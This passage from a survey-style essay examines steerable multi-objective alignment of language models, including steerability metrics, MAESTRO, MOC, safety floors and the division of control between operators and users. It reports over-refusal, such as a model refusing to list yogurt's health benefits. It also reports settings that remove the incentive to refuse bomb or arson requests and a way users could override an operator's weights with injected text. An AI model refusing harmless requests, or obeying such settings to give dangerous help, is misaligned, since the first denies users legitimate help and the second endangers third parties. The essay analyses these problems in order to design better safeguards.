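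Models left over from comparing algorithms may give users a poor set of choices. In the two-loss example, equal weights, PCGrad, MGDA on unit-length gradients and plain MGDA stopped at x = 0, 0.28, 0.40 and 0.60 from the same start. None of these models dominates another, but none is below 0. If users' weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and everyone picks the model closest to their own optimum, the average extra loss is 0.18. Two models placed deliberately at −0.5 and 0.5 reduce it to 0.08.

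With n well-placed models, the average extra loss is 1/(3n²). That is 0.33 for one model, 0.04 for three and 0.01 for five, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. Rame and colleagues found that it took many more than two fixed-weight models to match a soup made from two experts, which looks less favourable to menus. However, they averaged over random selections from eleven weightings, whereas a developer would space the models out.

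A few models are therefore enough when there are two objectives, the front is smooth and users have only rough preferences. The number of models needed grows quickly with the number of objectives. Even with weights in steps of 0.25, five objectives require 70 models.

Gaps also matter when a user has a firm limit. If the menu has models at −0.67, 0 and 0.67, a user with the earlier limit of 1.44 on L₂ has to take the model at 0, where L₁ is 1 instead of 0.64.

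Li and colleagues' experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness shows a much larger gap. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the non-dominated models are the two versions of GAPO, which are close together, and the two models trained on a single reward. Harmlessness falls from 6.81 for the more helpful GAPO model to −11.77 for the helpfulness-only model. A developer would probably withhold the helpfulness-only model and train another between the two. Merging two neighbouring models could also fill a gap, and would probably work better than merging the extremes because the neighbours' parameters should be closer together.

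Xie and colleagues mention that Microsoft's Bing Copilot offered such a menu, with modes for more accurate, more balanced and more creative answers. Separate models, hidden instructions or different amounts of randomness in choosing tokens could all produce three such modes, so the labels alone don't show which mechanism was used. The same would be true of a setting for tone, length or warmth. The mechanism can matter to users because later text in a conversation may override a hidden instruction but can't switch the conversation to another model.

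## Do steerable models deliver the trade-off that was requested?

A menu of fixed trade-offs offers few choices, but a developer can test each one before labelling it. A preference vector improves on such a menu only if the model's behaviour follows the vector. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), which trains controllers for humanoid robots to accept preference vectors, warns that "conditioning alone does not guarantee steerability". The paper tests how strongly behaviour responds when a weight changes, whether it always moves in the right direction, and whether the other objectives stay the same. If a language model fails such tests, its users are no better off than with a fixed trade-off and may wrongly believe they have a choice.

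### Covering the front and obeying the request

Most papers report hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area covered by rectangles drawn from the reference point to each outcome. In the tides example, the best policies for weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on thoroughness have expected scores of (0.785, 0.358), (0.585, 0.585) and (0.358, 0.785). Measured from the origin, they cover

0.358 × 0.785 + 0.227 × 0.585 + 0.2 × 0.358 ≈ 0.49

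This calculation does not use the preference weights. If a faulty model gave long answers to users who asked for brevity and short ones to users who asked for detail, the area would still be 0.49. Spread, the average distance between pairs of outcomes, would not change either.

Detecting the fault requires a measure that uses the requests. He et al. use Kendall's tau, which is the share of request pairs whose outcomes are in the right order minus the share whose outcomes are in the wrong order. Lee et al. also score each outcome with the user's requested weights and average the scores. The table applies these measures to four imaginary models.

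| Model | Hypervolume | Spread | Kendall's tau | Average weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the vector | 0.49 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Swaps the two ends | 0.49 | 0.40 | −1 | 0.46 |
| Ignores the vector | 0.34 | 0 | None (all tied) | 0.59 |
| Moves each score by 0.005 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.59 |

The model that swaps the two extremes has a larger hypervolume than the model that ignores the preference vector, although it serves users worse. A model whose outcomes barely change with the preference vector can still get a perfect tau, because tau measures the order of outcomes, not the distance between them. The average weighted score is the best single measure, but it depends on the scale of each reward.

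In real training, too, how well a model covers the range of trade-offs can differ from how well it follows the requested one. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to divide a city's resources among competing demands. It measured hypervolume and an ordering score, the rank correlation between an objective's weight and its outcome, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On three problems with 100 resources and 100 demands, it compared a plain neural network with two graph networks, which use the links between resources and demands.

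The network with the largest hypervolume had the lowest ordering score on all three problems. On one, its hypervolume was about four times that of the plain network (33.7 million against 7.9 million), but its ordering score was 0.54 against 0.82. If the rescaling is linear, 0.5 means no relationship, so this network's results hardly tracked the requested trade-offs. These were not language tasks, but a developer who selected a language model by hypervolume alone could also end up with one that responds poorly to the requested trade-off.

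### MAESTRO against separately trained models

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO, which trains a prompt-conditioned model on weights chosen by an adversary, with five alternatives. All used LLaMA-2-7B. For each pair of objectives, they requested eleven weightings in steps of 0.1 and scored the answers with the reward models used in training. The table shows averages over five random seeds on BeaverTails. The training times are for the harmlessness and helpfulness pair.

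| Method | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Weighted score, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | Weighted score, humour–helpful | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 8.87 | 1.51 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 6.98 | 1.23 | At least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 5.54 | 1.00 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 4.46 | 0.77 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 4.55 | 0.90 | 20.12 |

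MAESTRO's leads are larger than the variation between seeds, and its higher weighted score suggests that it gives users outcomes closer to what they asked for. Lee and colleagues left out Bone Soups' extrapolation step because the released code tunes it on data that overlap with the training set, and this may have put Bone Soups at a disadvantage. They tested no decoding methods, so the results don't show whether MAESTRO is better than MOD, which mixes the experts' predictions.

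The fifth alternative trained a separate model for each weighting. In Lee and colleagues' plots, MAESTRO matches or exceeds these models. In principle, separate models should do at least as well as a shared one, because each is trained for only one weighting. If MAESTRO beat them, they must have stopped short of the Pareto front, so matching them doesn't show that MAESTRO reached it.

The eleven separate models, each with a fixed trade-off, took 101.94 GPU hours to train, or about 9.3 hours each. MAESTRO took about as many GPU hours as one of them. On these figures, a developer can't justify specifying a single trade-off as a way to save training compute.

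The control can still fail if training goes slightly wrong. Lee and colleagues compared fixed distributions for sampling preference weights during training. Sampling near equal weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it made the Pareto front for humour and helpfulness collapse. Sampling closer to the extremes restored that front. A developer who had tested only the first pair would have missed the problem.

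MO-ODPO, which also puts the weights in the prompt, collapsed on both pairs when Lee and colleagues reimplemented it. More passes through the data improved the outcomes slightly but didn't spread them out. Gupta and colleagues had reported a well-spread front using a larger model, longer training and updates to all the parameters. Because the method depends heavily on the starting model, success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

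A narrow range of outcomes can also be correct, if there is little to trade between the objectives. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of answers in the same order. The rankings for harmlessness and helpfulness matched on only 26 per cent of pairs, well below the 50 per cent expected by chance, so answers that scored well on one objective tended to score badly on the other. For one pair of rewards on summaries, the figure was 44 per cent. When two scores are nearly independent, some answers do well on both, and training can find them whatever the weights. On that pair, MAESTRO produced almost the same summaries for every set of weights, and even the separately trained models differed only slightly.

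MAESTRO's control also carried over to objectives missing from its training. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on one pair of objectives and changed only the prompt to name the other pair. The model covered most of the Pareto front. Before training, the same prompts had produced a range of outcomes four to five times smaller. So the training seems to have taught the model to act on stated percentages in general. But both pairs included helpfulness, so only one objective in each test was new.

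### MOC and weights it had not seen

He and colleagues tested MOC on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. MOC adds a penalty when the rewards deviate from the requested vector. They requested eleven weightings from MOC, Rewarded Soups and Rewards-in-Context, but trained only five separate models for comparison.

| Objectives | Method | Kendall's tau | Hypervolume | Spread |
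|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and helpfulness | MOC | 1.00 | 14.18 | 1.44 |
| Humour and helpfulness | Separate models | 1.00 | 6.77 | 1.06 |
| Humour and helpfulness | Rewarded Soups | 1.00 | 6.10 | 1.01 |
| Humour and helpfulness | Rewards-in-Context | 0.78 | 6.69 | 1.26 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | MOC | 1.00 | 10.22 | 1.60 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | Separate models | 1.00 | 9.05 | 1.11 |
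| Harmlessness and helpfulness | Rewarded Soups | 0.96 | 8.91 | 1.02 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | Rewards-in-Context | 0.91 | 9.26 | 1.36 |

He et al. say that MOC significantly outperforms all the other methods on tau, but their figures show it tied with the separate models, which also had a perfect tau on both pairs. Eleven requests form 55 pairs, so the soups' score of 0.96 means that one pair was out of order, and a tau of 0.78 means that six were.

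MOC's advantage in this test is its coverage. This advantage is large for humour and helpfulness, but some of MOC's lead over the separate models comes from having eleven points counted to their five. In the tides example, leaving out the middle point reduces the hypervolume from 0.49 to 0.43.

The two comparisons also rank the older methods differently. Rewards-in-Context has a larger hypervolume than Rewarded Soups in He and colleagues' test but a smaller one in Lee and colleagues' test. The datasets and reference points differ, so the hypervolume values can't be compared between papers. Neither comparison includes the other paper's method, so they don't show whether MOC or MAESTRO is better.

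He and colleagues also tested MOC on four random sets of weightings that were not used in training. Its outcomes still followed the order of the weights, and in most cases they dominated those of Rewards-in-Context. With two objectives this is a fairly easy test, because training covered every weighting in steps of 0.1, so any new weighting is within 0.05 of a trained one. The result does show that the model learned more than eleven separate behaviours. With five objectives, the same grid would have 1,001 weightings, and new requests could be much further from any used in training.

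Even a model that follows the order perfectly may give users uneven control. In the two-loss example with L₂ multiplied by 4, the best setting for a weight w on L₁ is

x = (5w − 4) / (4 − 3w)

Weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give x = −1, −0.85, −0.6, −0.14 and 1. Moving the slider from 0.75 to 1 therefore covers 57 per cent of the front. A user could move the slider from 0 to 0.5 and notice little change.

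*Preference-Aware Pareto Steering for Multi-Task Speech LLMs* (2026) separates the preference a user requests from the training weight. The method looks for training weights that put the model at the requested relative distances from specialists trained on each objective. If we apply this rule to distances along the segment, a request for 0.8 on L₁ should lead to x = 0.6, which requires a training weight of 0.94.

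### Trained control and prompting

Telling an ordinary model the weights in plain language requires no training, so conditioned models need to steer better than prompting does. Luo and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-8B, varying the weight on helpfulness from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2 and giving the rest to humour. The trained methods, Rewards-in-Context and MOD, were separate models. They produced smooth, well-distributed fronts but generally lower rewards than the untrained methods. Prompting produced higher rewards but a less even distribution, and MATO combined high rewards with a more even distribution than prompting alone.

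This contrast rests on a plot of six weightings for each method, without a numerical measure of steerability. The trained models' lower scores are also surprising, because the test used the same reward models as their training. Luo and colleagues suggest that the test requests differed from the training requests, although both came from the same dataset. Fine-tuning may instead have damaged a model that was already good at following instructions. If so, the lower scores reflect this choice of training data and starting model rather than a general effect of steerability.

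Methods that leave the language model unchanged can also miss the requested trade-off. *PARM* (2025) points out that when developers train a separate reward model for each objective and combine them during generation, the answers may not match the requested preference vector. It proposes training a single reward model that takes the vector as an input, which moves the conditioning from the language model to the reward model.

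Published training times depend heavily on the set-up. In Luo and colleagues' test, Rewards-in-Context trained in 3.4 hours, about a fortieth of the 143.77 hours needed for the separate models, while MOD took 131.43 hours. In Lee and colleagues' test, Rewards-in-Context took about a fifth as long as the separate models.

MATO needs no training but takes 0.11 seconds longer per token than Rewards-in-Context. If both methods run on the same hardware, the extra time exceeds the 3.4 hours of training after about 110,000 tokens, or a few hundred long answers. MATO therefore takes less total time for preferences that few people will request, and a trained model takes less for a control that many people use. Running MATO's branches in parallel saved 0.01 to 0.04 seconds per token, which only slightly changes this comparison.

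### Trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, identifies two recurring failures in steering between helpfulness and harmlessness. The first is an "optimisation gap", where conflicting gradients lead to fragmented behaviour across preferences. All preferences share the model's parameters, so an update that improves answers for one can make them worse for another. The second is a "geometric gap", where a weighted sum can't reach parts of the Pareto front that curve inwards. In the paper's experiments, fixing only one gap was not enough.

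The tides example shows the geometric gap if we lower the middling answer's scores from 0.7 to 0.4 on both objectives. Neither the long answer, at (1, 0), nor the short one, at (0, 1), dominates it. But for every preference vector, its weighted score is 0.4, while the better of the other two scores at least 0.5, so a user who wants a compromise can't get one by adjusting the weights.

Tchebycheff scalarisation avoids this. It multiplies each objective's shortfall from an ideal point by that objective's weight, then picks the outcome whose largest product is smallest. If the ideal is (1, 1) and the weights are equal, the long and short answers each have a largest product of 0.5, and the middling one has 0.3. The middling answer wins for any weight on thoroughness between 0.375 and 0.625.

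The maximum has a sharp corner where the worst objective changes, which makes gradient training harder. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a smooth version, which training maximises:

S = −μ log( exp(w₁(z₁ − r₁)/μ) + … + exp(wₘ(zₘ − rₘ)/μ) )

Here rᵢ is the normalised reward for objective i, zᵢ is its ideal level and μ sets the smoothness. As μ approaches zero, the formula approaches the original rule, and for very large μ it ranks outcomes as a weighted sum does. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, the smooth rule gives each preference vector exactly one Pareto-optimal outcome. A small change in the vector then produces only a small change in the outcome. The proof covers problems small enough to list every state and action,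 so it does not extend to language models.

For language models, the geometric gap may be less important than the three-answer example suggests, because a model can choose among the answers at random. If it gives the long and short answers half the time each, its expected scores are (0.5, 0.5), higher on both objectives than the middling answer's (0.4, 0.4). More generally, mixing two policies with probabilities λ and 1 − λ gives expected rewards on the straight line between theirs. If every such mixture is available, the set of achievable expected rewards is convex and its front can't curve inwards.

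*Panacea* (2024) uses this property to argue that a weighted sum can recover the whole front. The proof assumes that a language model can represent any probability distribution over answers. Lee and colleagues call closure under mixing an idealisation for any single parameterised model, since a network with limited capacity may be unable to reproduce a mixture for every request at once. In the earlier example from Hu and colleagues, where three tasks had to share one direction, a weighted sum could not reach the balanced solution because the model's capacity was limited.

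Mixing also leaves a flat stretch between the long and short answers. At equal weights, every mixture of the two has a weighted score of 0.5, so they all tie. At any other weight, one of the two extremes scores highest, so a slider trained on this objective alone would jump from one extreme to the other instead of moving gradually between them.

The KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, removes the tie. With β = 0.5, raising the weight on thoroughness from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the probability of the long answer from 0.35 to 0.43. With β = 0.05, the same change increases it from 0.47 to 0.96. A weak penalty may therefore explain why a model's results include no intermediate trade-offs, even if the front doesn't curve inwards.

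A developer can easily check for an inward curve by choosing at random, for each request, between the two models on either side of the gap and calculating the average rewards. If the mixture matches or beats every other outcome found in the gap, there is no evidence of an inward curve in expected rewards. But a user who asked for a compromise might be unhappy to get a long answer one day and a short one the next. If every answer has to be balanced, expected reward is the wrong measure, and convexity in expected rewards doesn't help.

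Comparing a steerable model with separately trained models can't reveal the geometric gap if those models were also trained with weighted sums, as they were in Lee and colleagues' experiment, because both approaches would miss the same points. Switching to another rule may not close the gap. Jiang and colleagues trained with smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation and still had trouble where the front curved inwards and was broken into separate pieces.

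### Small models and automatic scores

A reward model can score an outcome highly even when the user didn't want it. On Anthropic's data, Lee and colleagues found that models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to answer, "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness reward used in training favoured these refusals, so by that measure the control had worked as intended, but a second harmlessness model not used in training penalised them.

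Lee and colleagues rescored every method's answers with such held-out reward models. MAESTRO stayed ahead on both BeaverTails and Anthropic's data, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind, probably because it had learned to reproduce the scores of particular reward models. On Anthropic's data, the refusals lowered every method's scores on both objectives when harmlessness had most of the weight. BeaverTails is the fairer test because its requests are harmful and a refusal is usually right. MAESTRO's lead there is good evidence that its control doesn't depend on one set of scorers.

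The humour results are harder to interpret. The classifier that scored humour favours short, casual replies over long explanations, and MAESTRO's prompt described humour as keeping the answer "brief and casual" and adding playful asides. A model could therefore follow the weights perfectly by changing the length and tone of its replies without becoming funnier. The conflict between humour and helpfulness in these tests may largely be a conflict between short and detailed answers.

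Human judges could settle some of this, and He and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence than reward models. A direct test would give people two answers to the same request, written for different weights, and ask which one emphasizes each objective more. Repeating this with smaller and smaller differences in the weights would show how many settings users can tell apart. If people can't distinguish 0.6 from 0.7, a slider with eleven positions gives them fewer than eleven distinct choices.

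The language models in these comparisons had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Lee and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens. Larger models might learn a control more easily, and they might follow plain instructions well enough to make special training unnecessary. Short answers to single requests don't show whether a model would keep to the same trade-off through a long conversation, where the preference vector makes up less and less of the prompt.

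## What a user's weights mean, and who should be allowed to set them

A model can follow its preference vector exactly and still do the wrong thing, either because the user meant something else by the weights or because the user had no right to set them.

### Exchange rates and target scores

MAESTRO treats weights of 0.8 and 0.2 as an exchange rate, so one point of the first reward is worth four points of the second. The points come from reward models that the user never sees. But the prompt expresses the weights as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", which sounds more like a request for amounts of each quality. Rewards-in-Context does treat the numbers as amounts, in the form of target scores, and MOC partly does too.

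Suppose a user enters 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for humour, and the model can give three answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Humour | Weighted score | Squared distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, with a good joke | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Entirely serious | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Adequate, with a weak joke | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0 |

The two readings rank the answers in opposite orders. The target reading even ranks the weak joke above the good one, although the answer with the good joke scores higher on both objectives. He et al. accept this in principle, stressing that higher rewards are not always better, because the aim is to match what the user expects. MOC softens the effect by also rewarding the weighted sum.

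How a developer defines the scores also affects the two readings differently. Adding 1 to every humour score leaves the weighted ranking unchanged but makes the entirely serious answer the closest to the target. Rescaling a reward can change the result under either reading.

The developer must also choose how to convert weights into targets. *Rewards-in-Context* (2024) treats the conversion as a maximisation problem over normalised scores with several constraints, and obtains a family of possible conversions. Suppose the conversion maximises the weighted sum of the two target scores. If the squares of the targets can add up to at most 1, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give targets of 0.97 and 0.24. If the limit applies to their fourth powers instead, the targets are 0.96 and 0.61. The same weights now give a humour target more than twice as high, and the user has no way of knowing which rule the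 developer picked.

Which reading is right depends on the quality. More accuracy is always welcome, so an exchange rate makes sense for it. Length is different, because someone who wants about 200 words dislikes both 50 and 800. Wolfert argues that real preferences often rise and then fall like this, and that weighted sums assume a measurement scale that preference data lack. He would ask each person how much they like each level of a quality before applying weights. That is feasible for an engineering project with a handful of stakeholders, but few chatbot users would do it for every quality before asking a question.

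### Weights inferred from the request

A second model could choose the weights for users who don't know what to enter. *Preference Orchestrator* trains a small network, called an adapter, to predict them from the request alone. It learns from ordinary comparisons. For each one, reward models score the preferred answer on every objective, and the scores r₁, …, rₘ become target weights:

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / (exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(rₘ/τ))

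where τ controls how unequal the weights are. The reasoning is that people preferred the answer because it balanced the objectives well, so its scores should reveal the right balance. A technical question might then get a high weight on accuracy and a request for a story a high weight on creativity. The developer can use the predicted weights to combine rewards during training, or offer them as a default to users who state none.

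In one experiment, the adapter set the weights for training Qwen2.5-7B on the four UltraFeedback objectives. GPT-4o then judged the models on three general benchmarks:

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.1 | 48.5 | 7.71 |
| PPO, single reward | 39.8 | 55.3 | 7.81 |
| Equal weights | 44.8 | 44.2 | 7.20 |
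| Weights from the adapter | 50.4 | 63.5 | 7.93 |

The adapter beat equal weights on all three benchmarks, but equal weights did worse than plain fine-tuning on two of them, so that baseline may have been poorly tuned. The benchmarks also measure general quality, and a model that scores higher on them may not make the trade-off its users would choose.

The rule for setting the target weights has a more basic problem, which is that it ignores the rejected answer. If the preferred answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, the rule with τ = 1 puts a weight of 0.73 on helpfulness. But if the rejected answer scored 3 and 0, the judge gave up a point of helpfulness to gain a point of harmlessness. A judge who uses a weighted sum would make that choice only if the weight on helpfulness were below 0.5. Because the rule looks only at the preferred answer's scores, an objective whose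 reward model usually gives high scores will get a large weight on almost every request.

The paper's theorem doesn't solve this problem. It gives lower bounds on how far each approach falls short of the best policy, and the adapter's bound shrinks to zero as its training data grow. But a lower bound of zero allows a shortfall of any size, so the theorem can't show that the adapter gets close to the best policy.

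Two people who send the same request get the same weights. The adapter can usefully learn that medical questions call for more caution than limericks, but not that one of the two people likes short answers.

### Utility functions and scored examples

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *UC-MOA*, doubt that language models can interpret numerical targets precisely enough, and they replace the numbers with a choice from a library of utility functions. A utility function turns an answer's scores on all the objectives into one number for how much a certain kind of user would like that combination. It need not be a weighted sum. A function that returns the lower of two scores, for instance, can favour a balanced answer that no weighted sum would pick.

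Each function in the library is a small neural network, trained to differ from the others both in its outputs and in how they change with the scores. To prepare the training data, the system scores every answer with every function and finds the function that ranks the answer highest relative to the rest of the data. It then adds a marker for that function to the prompt and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the answer, so the model learns to associate each marker with a style.

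Users can pick a function by entering a preference vector, which again raises the question of what the numbers mean, or by scoring a few example answers. If they score answers, the system chooses the function whose values have the smallest mean squared error against their scores. Scoring is easier for the user, but the system can choose the wrong function when a user scores harshly. Suppose a user gives two answers 0.2 and 0.4. A function that gives them 0.6 and 0.8 ranks them in the same order, but its error is 0.16. A function that gives them 0.4 and 0.2 reverses the order, but its error is only 0.04, so the system would choose it. More examples or a correction for each user's scoring habits would help.

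Every function in the library must rise when any score rises, so none can represent a preference for responses of about 200 words unless the developer redefines the length objective as closeness to 200 words.

Cheng and colleagues tested UC-MOA with people, which is rare in this field. Twelve volunteers compared its answers with those of Rewards-in-Context on five prompts that called for humour or helpfulness, without knowing which system wrote which answer. They preferred UC-MOA in 46 of 60 votes. The reported significance test treats the votes as independent, but all twelve people judged the same five pairs of answers, so the evidence is closer to five observations than to sixty. Because the volunteers voted for the answer that better satisfied both objectives, the study tests how well UC-MOA combines humour with helpfulness, but not whether it can find the right function for each person.

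### Learning weights from choices

Asking people to choose between answers avoids the problem of harsh and generous markers. Suppose that one answer is better by a on the first objective and another is better by b on the second. A person with weight w on the first objective is indifferent between them when

w·a = (1 − w)·b, or w = b/(a + b)

In the tides example, the long answer beats the middling one by 0.3 on thoroughness and loses by 0.7 on brevity. Someone who picks the long answer therefore gives thoroughness a weight above 0.7. If each new pair splits the remaining range in half, five choices narrow the weight to an interval of about 0.03.

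This approach also adjusts the weight for the units of the rewards, and the user never needs to see a number. If the developer multiplies every brevity score by ten, the same choice implies a weight above 0.96, and a model with the rescaled rewards and the new weight behaves as the old one did.

People's choices are noisy, however. Near the true weight, the two answers are almost equally attractive, so choices are nearly random and the last bit of precision takes the most questions. People may also choose for reasons that none of the objectives captures. If somebody picks long answers for the sources cited in them, the system will infer a preference for length.

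Comparisons can instead teach the system what the objectives are. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with two kinds of teachers: ordinary operators, who can tell whether it has grasped an object, and experts, who alone can judge whether the grasp is stable. LEMUR trains a separate reward model on each teacher's comparisons, then trains a set of policies that weigh the teachers differently. It doesn't learn these weights from feedback. Each stakeholder picks a finished policy, much as a user would choose from a menu of models. The experiments cover simulated movement and robot control, so they don't show whether the method works for language.

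The division of labour is attractive, but LEMUR requires more of its teachers than ordinary comparisons do. Each query specifies a slightly different trade-off among the underlying qualities, and the teacher must judge which behaviour is better under that trade-off. A person would struggle, for example, to compare behaviours by weighting speed at 62 per cent and energy at 38 per cent.

### When people cannot rank the outcomes

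All these methods assume that the user has weights to discover. But someone choosing between a blunt answer and a kind but vaguer one may be unable to say which is better, even after careful thought. Systems that learn from comparisons commonly discard these cases. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) instead treats "incomparable" as a legitimate reply. It cites the economist Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 that forcing a decision on someone who cannot choose violates that person's rationality.

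Incomparability differs from indifference. If a person were indifferent between the blunt answer and the kind one, any small improvement to the kind one would make them prefer it. But fixing a typo in the kind answer usually leaves the person just as undecided. No single utility function can represent this, because it would have to give the two original answers equal utility and the corrected answer a higher one.

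Drago and colleagues therefore keep a separate utility for each objective and let the judge give one of four replies: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the differences in utility between two outcomes. With two objectives, the probability of each reply is proportional to the exponential of its score:

- **First is better:** (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
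- **Second is better:** −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- **Equally good:** α
- **Incomparable:** γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

The constants α, β and γ describe how readily a particular judge gives the last two replies. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, an outcome that is better by 2 on both objectives wins with probability 0.73. If it is better by 2 on one and worse by 2 on the other, the judge calls the pair incomparable with probability 0.82.

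The model may exaggerate how often people are unable to compare two outcomes. With the same constants, an outcome that gains 2 on one objective and loses only 0.2 on the other is about twice as likely to be judged "incomparable" as "better". Yet most people would accept, for example, a slightly longer answer that was far more useful. A smaller γ reduces the problem. The model is also harder to fit than an ordinary reward model. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the properties they want has a convex loss for every reply.

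A range of weights describes such a person better than a single vector. Suppose someone is sure that thoroughness deserves a weight between 0.6 and 0.8 but can't be more exact. In the tides example, the middling answer is best below 0.7 and the long one is best above it, so this person's preferences don't determine which of the two to give. The short answer is never best within the range, so giving it would be a mistake. The system can offer both of the other answers, ask again or apply a default. If it applies a default, the developer or the algorithm is making the choice, even in a model with a slider. The user has no grounds for complaint if the default stays within the range, so the algorithm's choice has a modest but legitimate role.

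### Who bears the cost

Even if we know exactly what users want, we still have to decide whether they should get it. When a user asks for shorter answers, that user bears any loss of detail. The same is usually true of tone, though less so when the model drafts a message to somebody else. But helping with a dangerous request can injure people outside the conversation, who can't set any of the weights.

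Lee and colleagues illustrate MAESTRO's prompt format with the request "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful. How can I make a bomb?" The user could instead write 0% harmless and 100% helpful, which is at one end of the range on which the researchers test the model. In training, an answer to such a prompt earns no reward for being harmless. MOD gave encouraging advice about arson only when a weight was negative, but MAESTRO's normal range already includes a setting that removes any incentive to refuse.

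At less extreme settings, the weight still determines how much of other people's safety a user will give up for helpfulness. A user with a weight of 0.1 on harmlessness accepts a loss of up to nine points of harmlessness for each point of helpfulness gained. This would be a matter of taste if the loss fell on the user, but when it falls on strangers, the user is trading away safety that belongs to other people.

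Supporters of full user control can reply that developers often misjudge harm. Lee and colleagues' models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to list the health benefits of yogurt, and an adult who asks about hunting may reasonably resent a refusal. A novelist may need cruel dialogue, and a nurse may need to know which doses are lethal. These are good reasons to let users reduce needless caution, but they do not support a single control that also covers bombs, because the vector does not specify which kind of harm the user wants to discount. If a novelist sets harmlessness to zero to write a villain's speech, that setting also applies to every later request.

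Part of the problem is that harmlessness, as Lee and colleagues describe it, rewards both safety and politeness, so a user who wants blunter feedback has to lower a weight that also protects other people. If the objective were split, the developer could let users set the politeness weight and keep control of the safety weight. Some cases would still be hard to classify. For example, advice about a risky diet mainly endangers the user, but it could also endanger a child the user cooks for.

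### Floors, ranges and levels of control

Requiring a minimum weight on harmlessness does not guarantee a minimum level of harmlessness. Suppose a model can answer a dangerous request in three ways. Full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal scores 0 and 1, and general safety information scores 0.4 and 0.9. At a weight of 0.3 on harmlessness, the instructions score highest, with 0.7 against 0.55 for the safety information and 0.3 for the refusal. Any weight above 0.4 would prevent this. But if the instructions scored 3 for helpfulness on another request and the other scores stayed the same, the weight would have to exceed 0.74. No single minimum is safe for every request unless it is so high that users have almost no control left.

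The developer can instead set a floor on the outcome. If the developer rules out any answer that scores below 0.8 on harmlessness, the user can't get the instructions at any setting, and the user's weights decide between the other two answers. The floor has to hold for each answer, not just on average. The developer can enforce it by training with thresholds or by running a separate check on finished answers.

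But if the answer about yogurt wrongly gets a low harmlessness score, a floor prevents users from correcting the error. This is a reason to keep floors few and narrow, and to base them on specific dangers instead of a general harmlessness score.

Above the floor, the developer can limit each control to a range, such as answers of 50 to 500 words. Ranges are easier to justify when they refer to measured behaviour instead of weights.

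A developer can also give different controls to operators, the businesses that build products on a model, and to the people who use those products. A company that runs a homework tutor for children might fix a gentle tone and let pupils choose only the length of explanations. He and colleagues suggest that numerical vectors are well suited to "backend control" of attributes such as safety and factuality, which would mean that operators or developers set them. They think ordinary users could state their preferences in words, which a small module would translate into numbers.

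Such a hierarchy needs a secure way to enter the weights. Because MAESTRO's weights are plain text, a user might type a second set of percentages after the operator's, and a model trained to act on stated percentages might follow the wrong set.

### What developers' published rules let users change

AI companies' published rules for their assistants already divide authority in a similar way. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* combines root-level rules with user-level and guideline-level defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the model should prioritize the higher level when two conflict. For example, the hard safety boundaries should prevail when a user asks for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be roasted should generally prevail over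 a lower-level policy against abuse.

The two examples fit the distinction between harm to others and harm to oneself. A roast insults only the person who asked for it. OpenAI describes a relatively small set of rules that nobody can override, mostly prohibitions, and a larger set of defaults. Its stated aim is to maximise user freedom and developer control within safety constraints.

*Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, relies more on judgement. It distinguishes three "principals" whose instructions the model must balance: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and end users. It also offers heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. The Decoder reports that Anthropic moved from an earlier list of principles towards explaining why certain behaviours matter, and that rigid rules now apply only to "hard constraints", which are absolute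 prohibitions. A user's request can therefore influence how the model weighs helpfulness, but it can't remove a prohibition.

Such documents also show whose interests come first. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany says the constitution contributes meaningfully to transparency and points out that it even discusses the general precedence of Anthropic's interests over those of users and operators. A floor that protects strangers is easier to defend than one that protects the company that wrote it, and users can tell the two apart only if the developer publishes its reasons.

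Both companies rank their hard rules above helpfulness, so no gain in helpfulness can justify breaking one. Under a weighted sum, by contrast, a large enough gain on one objective outweighs any fixed loss on another. A preference vector could operate below the hard rules, on the defaults that users can already change in words.

### Three kinds of pluralism

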